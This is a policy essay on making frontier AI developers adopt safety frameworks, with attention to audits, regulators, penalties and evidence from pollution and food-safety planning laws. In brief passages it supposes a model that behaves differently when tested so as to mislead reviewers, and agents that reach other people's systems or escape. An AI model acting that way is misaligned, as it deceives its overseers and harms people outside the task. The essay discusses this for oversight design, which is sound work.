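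The government's own review supports the more important criticism. John McMillan, a former Commonwealth Ombudsman, reviewed the act's first three years, drawing on 136 written submissions and 496 survey responses. He reported in 2023 that, despite thousands of statements, there was no hard evidence that the act had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, as it was meant to. That doesn't prove the act had no effect, since abuses deep in a supply chain are hard to count and three years is a short time.

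A frontier developer has less excuse for a vague report than a supermarket, which may struggle to find out who picked the tomatoes in a supplier's sauce. The developer can test its own models and search its own records. Only a dozen or so companies have published safety frameworks, so the regulator could read every annual report in full and compare it with the previous one. *Broken Promises* could identify the unfulfilled promises only because both years' statements were public. If AI developers file their reports in confidence, outsiders won't be able to make this comparison, so the regulator will have to.

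## Checking the report and enforcing the duty

A developer's managers write the annual report and its directors approve it, and both look worse if it admits a failure. Honest managers can also overlook things. When Anthropic rated its biological weapons risk as very low in February 2026, it hadn't considered the contractor platforms where its filters weren't running. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check the report. A company that breaks its framework or misleads the regulator also needs to face a penalty large enough to notice.

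### What each kind of check can find

The lightest check is for a regulator to read the report. Ash's filters, which outside testers should beat fewer than 10 times in 1,000, failed their third quarterly test. A regulator who reads the results can ask what Ash did about the failure. To do this, the regulator needs the previous year's report and an unredacted copy of every version of the framework that applied during the year. But if Ash's staff had repeated the third test until they got a result below 10, and reported only that result, the regulator would see only a pass.

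In *a compliance review*, an outsider compares the company's conduct with its framework, using test logs, records of release decisions and private interviews with staff. The repeated tests would show up in the logs. But a reviewer can seldom read everything. Suppose Ash's staff made 1,000 decisions under the framework in a year and 10 broke its rules. A reviewer who checked 50 decisions at random would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all 10, and would need to check about 260 to bring that chance below 5 percent. Concentrating on the riskiest decisions would help.

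In a compliance review, the reviewer accepts the framework as written. If Ash had kept the first draft of its cyber clause, which promised only "appropriate safeguards", a reviewer could hardly have failed it. In an *adequacy review*, the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough. The reviewer might attack Ash's filters with new methods and question the limit itself, since a filter that fails 9 times in 1,000 will fail about 900 times against criminals who make 100,000 attempts. This requires access to the model, computing power, rare expertise and a standard of adequacy, which none of the three state acts sets. A model that behaves differently when tested could also mislead an outside reviewer as easily as it misleads its developer.

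*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. They can follow a decision while managers are still arguing about it, and they may notice things that nobody thought to record, such as a platform running without filters. But they may come to share their colleagues' assumptions, and they can know about a problem without the power to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the problems they found.

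Evaluators at one company also can't compare it with its rivals, so a regulator still has to read all the reports. Without a law, these outsiders get only the access the company chooses to give. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and independently verify safety claims.

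### Illinois' yearly audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a compliance audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York law when the governor signed the act in July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty begins, so if Birch, the small invented developer, qualified on 1 January 2028, its duty would begin on 31 March.

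Under the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the audit covers broken commitments as well as missing documents, but not whether the commitments were adequate.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have spent decades writing such standards for company accounts, but AI safety has very few, so two competent auditors could reasonably examine quite different things.

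The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, it may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. These limits are sensible for a file that describes how to steal model weights. But the company initially decides which files are sensitive, and an auditor without notes will have trouble defending a critical finding later.

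The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, explaining any material deviations and recommending improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out their safety duties.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. National Law Review (2026) describes the same procedure in the signed act, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the version both chambers passed kept the rules on access and publication.

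The officials who enforce the act may therefore see no more of the audit than the public does. They can request access to the report, but the bill allows the company to redact that copy too. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to have some unredacted reports, but the bill doesn't give officials a clear right to demand them. A legislature copying the Illinois model could easily add that right.

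The bill sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company must have a framework and hire an auditor starting on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine, and informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A critical report carries no penalty in itself, but a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so an auditor who describes a material deviation gives the attorney general much of the material for a case.

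Developers could later avoid the Illinois rules by complying with a federal law that the state recognises as equivalent. The state can recognise only a federal law that also requires independent audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, a developer chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. The act bans payments tied to results, but an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract.

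An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that an auditor's independence matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Factories there usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, picked at random, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits depend more on judgement than pollution measurements do, so they would be harder to repeat. But a generous judgement is also harder to expose than a false number, so the auditor's independence matters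 more.

In September 2026, California added two laws on outside checks, SB 813 on outside verification of AI and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer some protection from lawsuits by people the model harmed. Such protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it would also leave injured people to bear the cost of a certifier's mistake. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register helps a regulator spot auditors with poor records, but enrolling does not test their competence.

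Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, rejects that kind of protection. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal system in which the government sets minimum standards for safety frameworks and itself examines each developer. The examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. Passing would not give the developer immunity from lawsuits.

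ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market in private verifiers today. If enough good verifiers emerged for a particular hazard, such as cyberattacks, the government would accredit them to help check compliance. At first, the government would examine each developer, and so would a verifier of the developer's choice. Once the market matured, two verifiers would examine each developer, and the government would assign one of them. Government examiners would still do some of the work, and only they would judge whether frameworks were adequate.

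Several details of the plan resemble the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. Each verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer and would have to rotate between developers. If two examinations of the same company reached markedly different results, the regulator would investigate why. Verifiers would also become liable for negligent work once the government relied mainly on them.

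The plan depends heavily on the government's ability to hire. ARI expects officials' expertise to keep pace as the number of models grows, and expects them to run short only of time. That may be optimistic, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one, and ARI itself suggests using a national laboratory's special pay rules. Still, under the Illinois alternative, each developer chooses among a handful of new auditing firms, whose staff developers may also try to recruit.

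### Australia's regulator and embedded evaluators

Australia plans to divide the work between two bodies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess models, according to Information Age. A new regulator would enforce the duties and, as Mayger reported, could impose "significant penalties". The Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find people who can test the models.

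The plan follows the Rapid Review that the government commissioned from its own agencies after the Medicare breach. The government has not released the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The review's 18 recommendations include mandatory reporting of misaligned AI behaviour, AI safety incidents and cyber incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). A duty to report misaligned behaviour could go well beyond the American acts, which don't require a developer to report loss of control until someone is hurt.

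The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offence covering a model's harmful conduct. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and a company has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribe. If an AI offence worked the same way, a developer would rely on its framework and annual reports to show that it had been careful. If those documents showed that managers knew a safeguard was failing and did not fix it, prosecutors could rely on them too.

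A criminal offence helps only if somebody investigates. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage.

In an October letter to Albanese, the Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair of Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended giving independent experts access to AI companies' systems and requiring those experts to report risks to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report. Reporting to the government matters because an evaluator who answers only to the company has little more power than the company's own safety staff.

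The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed in November. According to Piper Alderman, it recommends embedded evaluators at frontier laboratories and suggests that companies training models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Laboratories would then not have to house a separate team for every country that uses their models, but Australia would depend on the access other governments had negotiated. The report also recommends more funding for Australia's institute and, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI.

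### Whether a company's own report can be used against it

The committee would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of some of the information it must report. This *limited-use* protection would cover what a company tells certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company on the evidence they found.

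OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government about the Medicare breach. A company that fears a fine will want its lawyers to study an incident before reporting it, and it has one less reason to delay if the notice can't be used against it. But a company could promptly disclose its worst conduct and then argue, whenever the regulator brought a case, that the evidence came from the protected notice. The law would need to state that the regulator can use records it obtains separately, even if officials learned where to look from the notice.

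Australia is taking the opposite approach to infrastructure. Its Department of Home Affairs wants to make companies' annual reports admissible in penalty proceedings. Both positions make sense because the documents serve different purposes. A company sends an incident notice quickly, often before it knows what went wrong, and the notice is useful mainly because it is early. Directors have months to check an annual report, and protecting it from use in penalty proceedings would remove much of their reason to check it.

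ARI proposes a similar approach for quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research. A company would never be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, or for mistakes it corrected in good faith. It could be penalized for knowingly false statements and missing records.

### An alleged breach in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties from large developers that break their own frameworks. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the "High" level for cyber risk. The group argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

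OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it was interpreting its own rule after a critic had accused it of breaking the rule. Courts often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against the party that drafted it. Treating safety frameworks the same way would give developers a reason to write clearly. An auditor could also record, before a release, how the company interprets each applicable rule.

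The Midas Project couldn't take its claim to court, because only the attorney general can bring a case under California's act. Illinois has the same restriction. This protects companies from many weak lawsuits, but it also makes enforcement depend on one official's priorities and budget.

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Frameworks come from a voluntary code, so breaking one is not in itself an offence in the EU. The Commission would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act, although it must consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

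### Penalties compared with revenue

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these limits with four levels of revenue.

| Annual revenue | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty | EU maximum |
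|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the American threshold | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million |
| $800 million, Ash | 0.125% | 0.375% | $24 million |
| $50 billion, an illustrative large developer | 0.002% | 0.006% | $1.5 billion |
| $400 billion, about what Google's parent Alphabet earned in 2025 | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | $12 billion |

Alphabet earns $1 million about every 80 seconds. Even for Ash, the state penalties are a weak reason to postpone a launch. Ash takes in about $15 million a week, so a week's delay that lost it a tenth of that would cost more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The violation might also go unnoticed, which makes the expected fine smaller.

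If Illinois treated Ash's nine exceptions to a testing rule as separate violations, the maximum fine would be $25 million, with $1 million for the first and $24 million for the other eight. A court might instead treat them as one continuing failure. Publicity could hurt a company more than the fine, particularly if it sells to banks and governments, but an AI law shouldn't rely on customers to punish violations.

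Australian infrastructure law would be no better a model. Its proposed maximum of 500 penalty units comes to A$825,000 for a company at the 2025 value of a unit. EconoTimes reports that the government has not yet set penalty amounts for the planned AI regulator. A penalty tied to turnover would make more sense than a fixed sum because the companies covered differ so much in size. Heavier fines would also give developers more reason to promise less in their frameworks, which makes a legal minimum for those frameworks more important.

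Some breaches call for stopping a model instead of fining its developer, because a fine months later would not protect people the model was about to endanger. ARI would let senior federal officials order a temporary halt to a model's development or use in extreme cases. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

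### Developers based abroad

American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines. If a Californian developer refused to pay an Australian fine, Australia could seize only the company's assets in Australia, such as money in a local subsidiary's bank account. A developer with a large data centre in Sydney has more to lose than one that sells subscriptions from overseas.

Information Age reported that the Australian government wants companies to train models in the country partly because it expects to gain "access and influence" over them. In its October letter, the committee proposed making early access for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, a condition of training frontier models there. Strict conditions could lead a company to train its models elsewhere and still sell them to Australians, so the safety duties should apply to anyone who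 offers a frontier model in the country, wherever it was trained.

A state can also make compliance a condition of doing business, as Illinois does with its disclosure statement. But the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large company could treat as a fee.

A complete ban on a foreign developer would be a much stronger threat, but it would also hurt hospitals and businesses that rely on the developer's models. The more they rely on those models, the less likely the government is to carry out the threat. A regulator would do better with intermediate steps, such as barring the company first from government contracts and then from taking new customers.

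None of this works well against a developer that has no local office and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Australia could not collect a fine from the developer or recall the downloaded copies, but it could still regulate the local companies that host the model or build products on it.

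## Deciding whether to make the duty compulsory

Laws that require companies to plan for the risks they create have reduced pollution and probably food poisoning, but regulators have often struggled to check the plans. This kind of law suits frontier AI, although developers have strong reasons to plan badly. A legislator has to decide how much to require, which law should contain the requirements and who will check the plans.

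### The legislator's options

| What the law requires | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so frameworks stay voluntary | Companies can start quickly and adjust as they learn | Breaking a promise carries no penalty | The US administration |
| Publication of a framework | It costs little and lets outsiders compare promises | Readers can't see whether the company kept them | California, although it also makes companies follow their frameworks |
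| A framework, board approval and an annual report | Directors answer for both the plan and the results | A careless board may sign whatever management drafts | No government yet |
| Particular safeguards | Officials can easily check them | They may soon be out of date | The EU, for a short list of banned uses |

Legislators must also choose between extending infrastructure law and writing a separate AI law. Extending infrastructure law would be quicker in Australia, which already has a regulator, a reporting form and a minister who can add assets by rule. Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia have both asked for the law's stricter rules to cover data centres. But the law protects assets, so extending it would still not cover most of the harm a working model can do to other people.

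California, New York and Illinois wrote separate AI laws, and Australia plans to do the same. A separate law can start from harm to the public and can cover a developer with no data centre in the country. Australia could sensibly use infrastructure law to protect the data centres and an AI law to govern what developers do with their models.

Voluntary measures can take effect sooner than legal requirements. The White House Accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. But a company can leave the Accord as quickly as it joined.

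### When a planning duty works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares planning duties with the two main alternatives, rules about equipment and rules about results. A meat processor, for example, might have to use a certain type of refrigerator or keep Salmonella in its meat below a limit.

Rules that require particular equipment work best when companies are alike and their technology changes slowly. Rules that require particular results work best when officials can measure those results cheaply. A planning duty is most useful when neither set of conditions holds, so difficulty in measuring results is a reason for one. It fails when a company's interests differ from the public's and officials can't check how well the company planned or whether it followed the plan.

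Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that its uses are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules to be the main form of regulation. A ban on using data about race, for instance, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent the developer from checking whether the model did so. They would still allow fixed rules for well-understood problems. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

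Frontier developers are less varied than the AI industry as a whole. Only a dozen or so have published frameworks, and they build broadly similar general-purpose models. But their technology changes fast, so fixed rules are a poor choice for tests of dangerous capabilities. Other parts of their work are more stable. They all store model weights and connect agents to networks, so a law could require strong login protection for the weights and a complete log of what agents do online during training. A planning duty could cover the rest, including the capability tests.

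Whether developers' interests match the public's is a harder question. Coglianese and Lazer model a company's choice in two steps. It first decides whether to spend an amount *C* on planning, without knowing what it will find. After planning, it learns *M*, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Without any law, the company plans only if the value of *M* it expects is greater than *C*, and it carries out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. This gives four cases:

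| Does planning pay for the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Massachusetts wrote its law on toxic chemicals for the second case. Factories must look for ways to use fewer chemicals but don't have to adopt any of them. About 80 percent of facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many saved money.

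Frontier developers mostly belong in the last two rows. They would test their models anyway, because they want to know what they are selling, but a safeguard that delays a launch usually costs them money. Coglianese and Lazer show why a law can't simply require such companies to act on what they find. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of discovering a change that saves it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000, so the company will go ahead if searching costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance of discovering a hazard that officials will make it spend $2 million to fix, the expected value of searching falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not looking.

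California's rule on internal use has this weakness, because a developer that conducts no risk assessment has nothing to send the state.

The law must also make it more expensive to skip a safeguard than to adopt it. Suppose a safeguard would delay a launch by four weeks and cost Ash, the invented developer, $6 million, and officials have an even chance of noticing if Ash leaves it out. If Ash cared only about money, the fine would have to exceed $12 million for it to adopt the safeguard, twelve times California's maximum for a violation. An audit that raised the chance of detection to 90 percent would reduce the necessary fine to about $6.7 million, so better checking can only partly make up for a low maximum fine.

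### Results in other industries

The best evidence on compulsory planning comes from 14 American states that adopted it for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. A national trend is unlikely to explain the result because the study compares states, but the states that passed these laws may also have been stricter with polluters in other ways.

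*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* examined pollution-prevention programs more broadly, using data on nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years. State programs reduced the average facility's yearly releases by 11 to 15 percent. Fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that officials could easily monitor, which supports the view that how well these duties work depends on officials checking compliance. Because the study treats the programs as voluntary or nearly voluntary, its figures give only a rough idea of what a compulsory duty would achieve.

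Food safety has a closer equivalent of a safety framework. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a processor identifies each step at which it can control contamination, sets a limit for that step, monitors it and keeps records. The United States introduced HACCP for meat and poultry in the late 1990s. According to Coglianese and Lazer's figures, Salmonella then fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the government had also set limits on Salmonella, so planning may explain only part of the improvement.

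A later study of fruit juice has a stronger design. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied a difference-in-differences method to illness data from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. They found that the juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year.

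Besides requiring a plan, however, the juice rule made processors reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, according to the trade publication Just Food. The food processors' association NFPA had wanted the government to go further and require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment for all juice, because it thought this would work better than HACCP alone. An industry with a proven safeguard may prefer a fixed rule, but AI developers don't yet have anything as reliable as pasteurisation.

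The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the American chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal planning rule dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

Compliance with the food rules was poor in the early years. Federal inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line they had chosen to inspect wasn't running. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated it. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the company hadn't fully analysed its hazards.

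The meat inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they weren't trained to judge whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to examine, so it would need expertise more than a large staff. But it would repeat the meat inspection agency's mistake if it hired people who could only check whether a company followed its framework.

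Lighter measures have mixed records too. The 33/50 program was a voluntary American scheme to cut certain toxic releases by 33 and then 50 percent. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, cite one study that credits it with significant reductions and another that finds no effect after allowing for changes over time. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also cite evidence that companies' voluntary reports to the US government of their greenhouse gas reductions were strategically biased.

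Compulsory disclosure may work somewhat better. American factories have had to report their toxic releases publicly since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by 37 percent between 1988 and 1993. The economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think planning requirements deserve wider use but doubt that their effects are large or reliable enough to make them the main means of protecting the environment. A legislator should probably expect the same of AI frameworks and add better rules where they are available.

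### How far the results apply to rare disasters

Pollution and food poisoning are common enough for researchers to count, but catastrophes are much harder to study. If each of twelve developers had a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year, there would be a 30 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. If a new law halved the risk, that chance would rise to 55 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked.

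Researchers would also lack a comparison group. Bennear could compare factories in states with and without planning laws, but nearly all the leading AI developers sell in California and come under the same act.

The older studies support a more limited conclusion, that companies required to plan take more precautions, at least when the precautions are cheap or officials can monitor the results. Nobody knows whether an AI developer would choose the precautions that prevent a catastrophe. A regulator could learn something from more frequent failures, such as agents gaining access to other people's systems or testers getting past a filter, but it would have to assume that a company which reduces these failures also becomes less likely to cause a disaster. That is plausible for escaped agents, since small and large breaches may have the same causes, but less so for biological weapons.

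### Who wants what, and the objections

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The company released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit the laws of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. OpenAI said the states were beginning to create a de facto national framework. A common standard helps a company that would otherwise face different rules in each state.

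OpenAI already had a safety framework, so the Illinois act burdens it less than a rival without one, which may be why it endorsed the act. But the public can benefit whatever OpenAI's motives were, because the act lets auditors examine the company every year and will still apply if its interests change. The endorsement is not evidence that OpenAI would accept board approval or an annual report, because the act requires neither.

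The US administration prefers voluntary measures. Besides the Accord, an executive order has set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under it. Supporters can argue that officials can adjust such a regime without waiting for Congress, and that strict American rules might help foreign competitors. These advantages matter while everyone is still learning what works. But several developers have already weakened their promises to pause, partly because of competition, and a voluntary regime gives the government no way to enforce the promises that remain.

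Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, would use existing laws first. Its report *Harnessing data and digital technology* recommends rules specific to AI "only as a last resort". The commission thinks AI is likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 percent over a decade, and worries that poorly designed regulation could stop businesses from adopting the technology.

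This is a good argument against regulating every business that uses AI, but a weaker one against a duty on a dozen or so developers. The commission's own test could also allow such a duty where existing law fails. No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told Parliament they would welcome a requirement. Developers might release their models later in Australia if the law is burdensome, which is a reason to keep the duty close to what other countries require.

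In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for everyone who develops or deploys AI. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of one submission on the plan, argues that a single set of rules for so many organisations would regulate some too heavily and others too lightly. The submission supported meaningful duties on frontier developers, on the grounds that requiring them to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference. Good Ancestors' proposals for incident reporting also focus on developers.

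A hospital can cause serious harm by using an ordinary model badly, but hospitals already answer to health regulators, who understand patient care better than an AI regulator would. Developers have no equivalent regulator.

Other critics think these duties are too weak and fear that companies will produce documents without changing what they do. Coglianese and Crum also warn of firms that "go through the motions". One critic of the food rules argued that companies had little reason not to falsify their records.

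California's experience adds to these critics' worries. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the successor bill as "very light-touch" and lists the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, but noted that some groups may not have had time to reconsider.

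Weak planning duties are a reason to strengthen the checks rather than abandon plans. A written framework gives an auditor something to test, and a law can add fixed limits, as the American government did for Salmonella. Coglianese and Crum also suggest stricter oversight for a technology with a bad record, including more frequent monitoring or official approval of the company's plan. After the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. But if the stricter rules depended only on the number of reported incidents, companies would have a reason to report fewer, so a regulator should also consider how quickly the company noticed the problem and whether it fixed the cause.

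### What the duty would cost

The largest developers should be able to afford all three parts of the duty. Suppose a company employs 20 people at $500,000 each to maintain the framework, prepare the board's papers and write the report, and pays another $5 million for outside checks. The total, $15 million, is about a week's revenue for Ash. It is 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year, but a sixth for Birch, which earns $90 million. A law that covers companies like Birch should therefore allow them a simpler report and less frequent audits.

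A legislator can ask how much harm the duty would have to prevent to cover its cost, as Australian officials did for their infrastructure rules. If twelve developers each spent $15 million a year, the total would be $180 million. The duty would cover that cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points. For a $1 billion catastrophe, about the smallest that California's property threshold covers, the duty would have to lower the chance by 18 percentage points, which is hardly plausible.

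The economic case therefore depends mainly on preventing the largest disasters, where the evidence is weakest. Preventing deaths and finding ordinary breaches sooner would add to the benefits.

Delays could be a bigger burden than preparing the documents. The duty works as intended if Ash postpones a launch because its filters don't work, but if Ash postpones a safe launch because an auditor is busy, the public loses something too. It therefore makes sense to check most decisions afterwards and require advance approval only for the most dangerous ones.

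The number of covered models will also grow. The summary on Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the American compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each new release requires another transparency report, but a company needs only one framework and one annual report however many models it has.

### Whether one framework could satisfy several governments

The three American acts are similar enough for a developer to run a single compliance program, according to the same summary. The developer can build its incident procedures around the shortest deadline.

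Formal recognition of other jurisdictions' rules has barely begun. California may accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own if they are at least equivalent, and Illinois also has a provision for equivalent federal laws. Neither provision covers foreign rules. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A national standard would reduce duplication, but a weak one could remove protections that states had passed.

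Australia could accept a framework written for California or the EU and ask only for what is missing, which at present would include the governing body's approval and an annual report. The developer could then send every regulator the same framework, board resolution and report, with a short annex on local contacts and incidents in each country. Governments would first need to agree on minimum contents, because otherwise companies would write their frameworks to meet the least demanding requirements.

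Australia can accept the same documents as another government and still judge them for itself. It should keep its own power to question and penalise developers, because officials in California may take little interest in a breach of an Australian health portal.
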